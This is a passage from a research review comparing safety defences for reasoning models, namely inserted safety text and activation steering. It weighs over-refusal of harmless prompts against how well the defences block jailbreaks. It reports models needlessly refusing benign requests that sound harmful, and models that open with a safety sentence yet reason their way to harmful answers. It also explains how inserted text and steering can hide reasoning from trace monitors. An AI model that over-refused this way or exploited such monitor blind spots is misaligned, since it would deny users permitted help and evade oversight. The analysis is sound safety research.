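The benefit would shrink too, because the harmful prompts are mostly jailbreaks and so are just as unrepresentative. Olmo-3-7B-Think answers only 3.4% of the plain requests in AdvBench, so if all 1,000 harmful requests were of that kind, the defence would have only 34 harmful answers to prevent. Its value therefore depends heavily on how many users try to get around the model's refusals.

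### The developers' case

Developers of text methods have two main replies to Ri and colleagues' verdict. One is that the problem can be solved by a good test for when to insert the text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a similar criticism of SafePath, arguing that unconditional insertion triggers needless safety reasoning on harmless queries. Ri and colleagues didn't test SafeThink or SafeCompass, which act only when the trace looks unsafe.

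This reply is partly persuasive, but a gate isn't enough by itself. PSR and SafeRemind are also conditional, and they raised over-refusal in Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning nearly as much as SafePath did. A gate helps only if it can distinguish harmful requests from ones that merely sound harmful. SafeRemind's gate depends on the model's certainty, which has no particular connection to harm. PSR's gate depends on the model's own judgment of harm, and the model is prone to misjudge alarming prompts.

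The other reply concerns the choice of tests and settings. The adapted SafeThink refused 5.8% of everyday instructions, close to the roughly 5% that the undefended model refuses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a more relevant test of SafeCompass, measuring over-refusal on OR-Bench, and found that it had the best balance among the methods they compared. This result is the best evidence that a gated text method can avoid the trade-off, though it comes from the method's own developers.

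Ri and colleagues also ran SafeRemind with different settings from the original. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* describes inserting a text that lists categories of harm, at most once and at a paragraph break. Ri and colleagues allowed up to three insertions of a shorter question and looked for a drop in entropy relative to the previous ten tokens. The published results don't show whether the original version would perform better or worse.

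### Whether the verdict extends to steering

Ri and colleagues didn't test activation steering, so their results don't directly show that it would have the same side effects. But there is a strong reason to expect similar effects from steering near the start of the trace. If an early vector works by changing the next word, as in the Llama-8B distillation, it is in effect another way of inserting text, and the model would continue the resulting cautious opening as it would one written by a person.

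The evidence on harmless prompts supports the same conclusion. The edit by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues doubled refusals of everyday instructions when used without its gate. The gate prevented this, but a gate trained to separate plainly harmful requests from ordinary ones could easily turn on the edit by mistake for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The text methods did badly on such prompts.

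The argument is weaker for a vector that stays active throughout the trace. A harmfulness direction might change how the model judges the request at each step, which a single inserted sentence may not do. That could help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could make harmless requests look harmful and cause even more over-refusal. A fairly small experiment could compare the methods by running SafePath, SafeThink and a vector on one model with the harmless prompts from Ri and colleagues.

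### What monitors can learn from the trace

All three text methods also changed the traces. Ri and colleagues repeated their count of switches in stance, both in total and for those that affected the answer. Across the three methods and four models, 22 of the 24 averages fell. With SafePath, Olmo-3-7B-Think's average fell from 1.43 switches per trace to 0.56, and its average for switches that affected the answer fell from 0.19 to 0.03.

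Ri and colleagues take this as a sign that inserted text suppresses what little deliberation there was. But Olmo-3-7B-Think also refused far more prompts with SafePath, so a simpler explanation is that a model that refuses from its first sentence has no reason to change its stance. Comparing only traces with the same outcome would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Either way, people who monitor traces see fewer switches in stance, which can reveal that a model identified a risk and then produced reasoning to dismiss it. The raw counts overstate this loss, because most switches had no effect on the answer even before the defence.

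Inserted text can also mislead a monitor. Every SafePath trace mentions safety, so a monitor that searches for safety concerns will always find one. In examples that Ghosal and colleagues published, models opened with the SafePath sentence and then reasoned their way to a harmful answer. A developer can reduce this problem by recording the inserted words and hiding them from the monitor, although the model may repeat them in its own sentences. Steering with a vector leaves no inserted words to hide, and a monitor that reads only the text can't identify which sentences the model wrote under steering.
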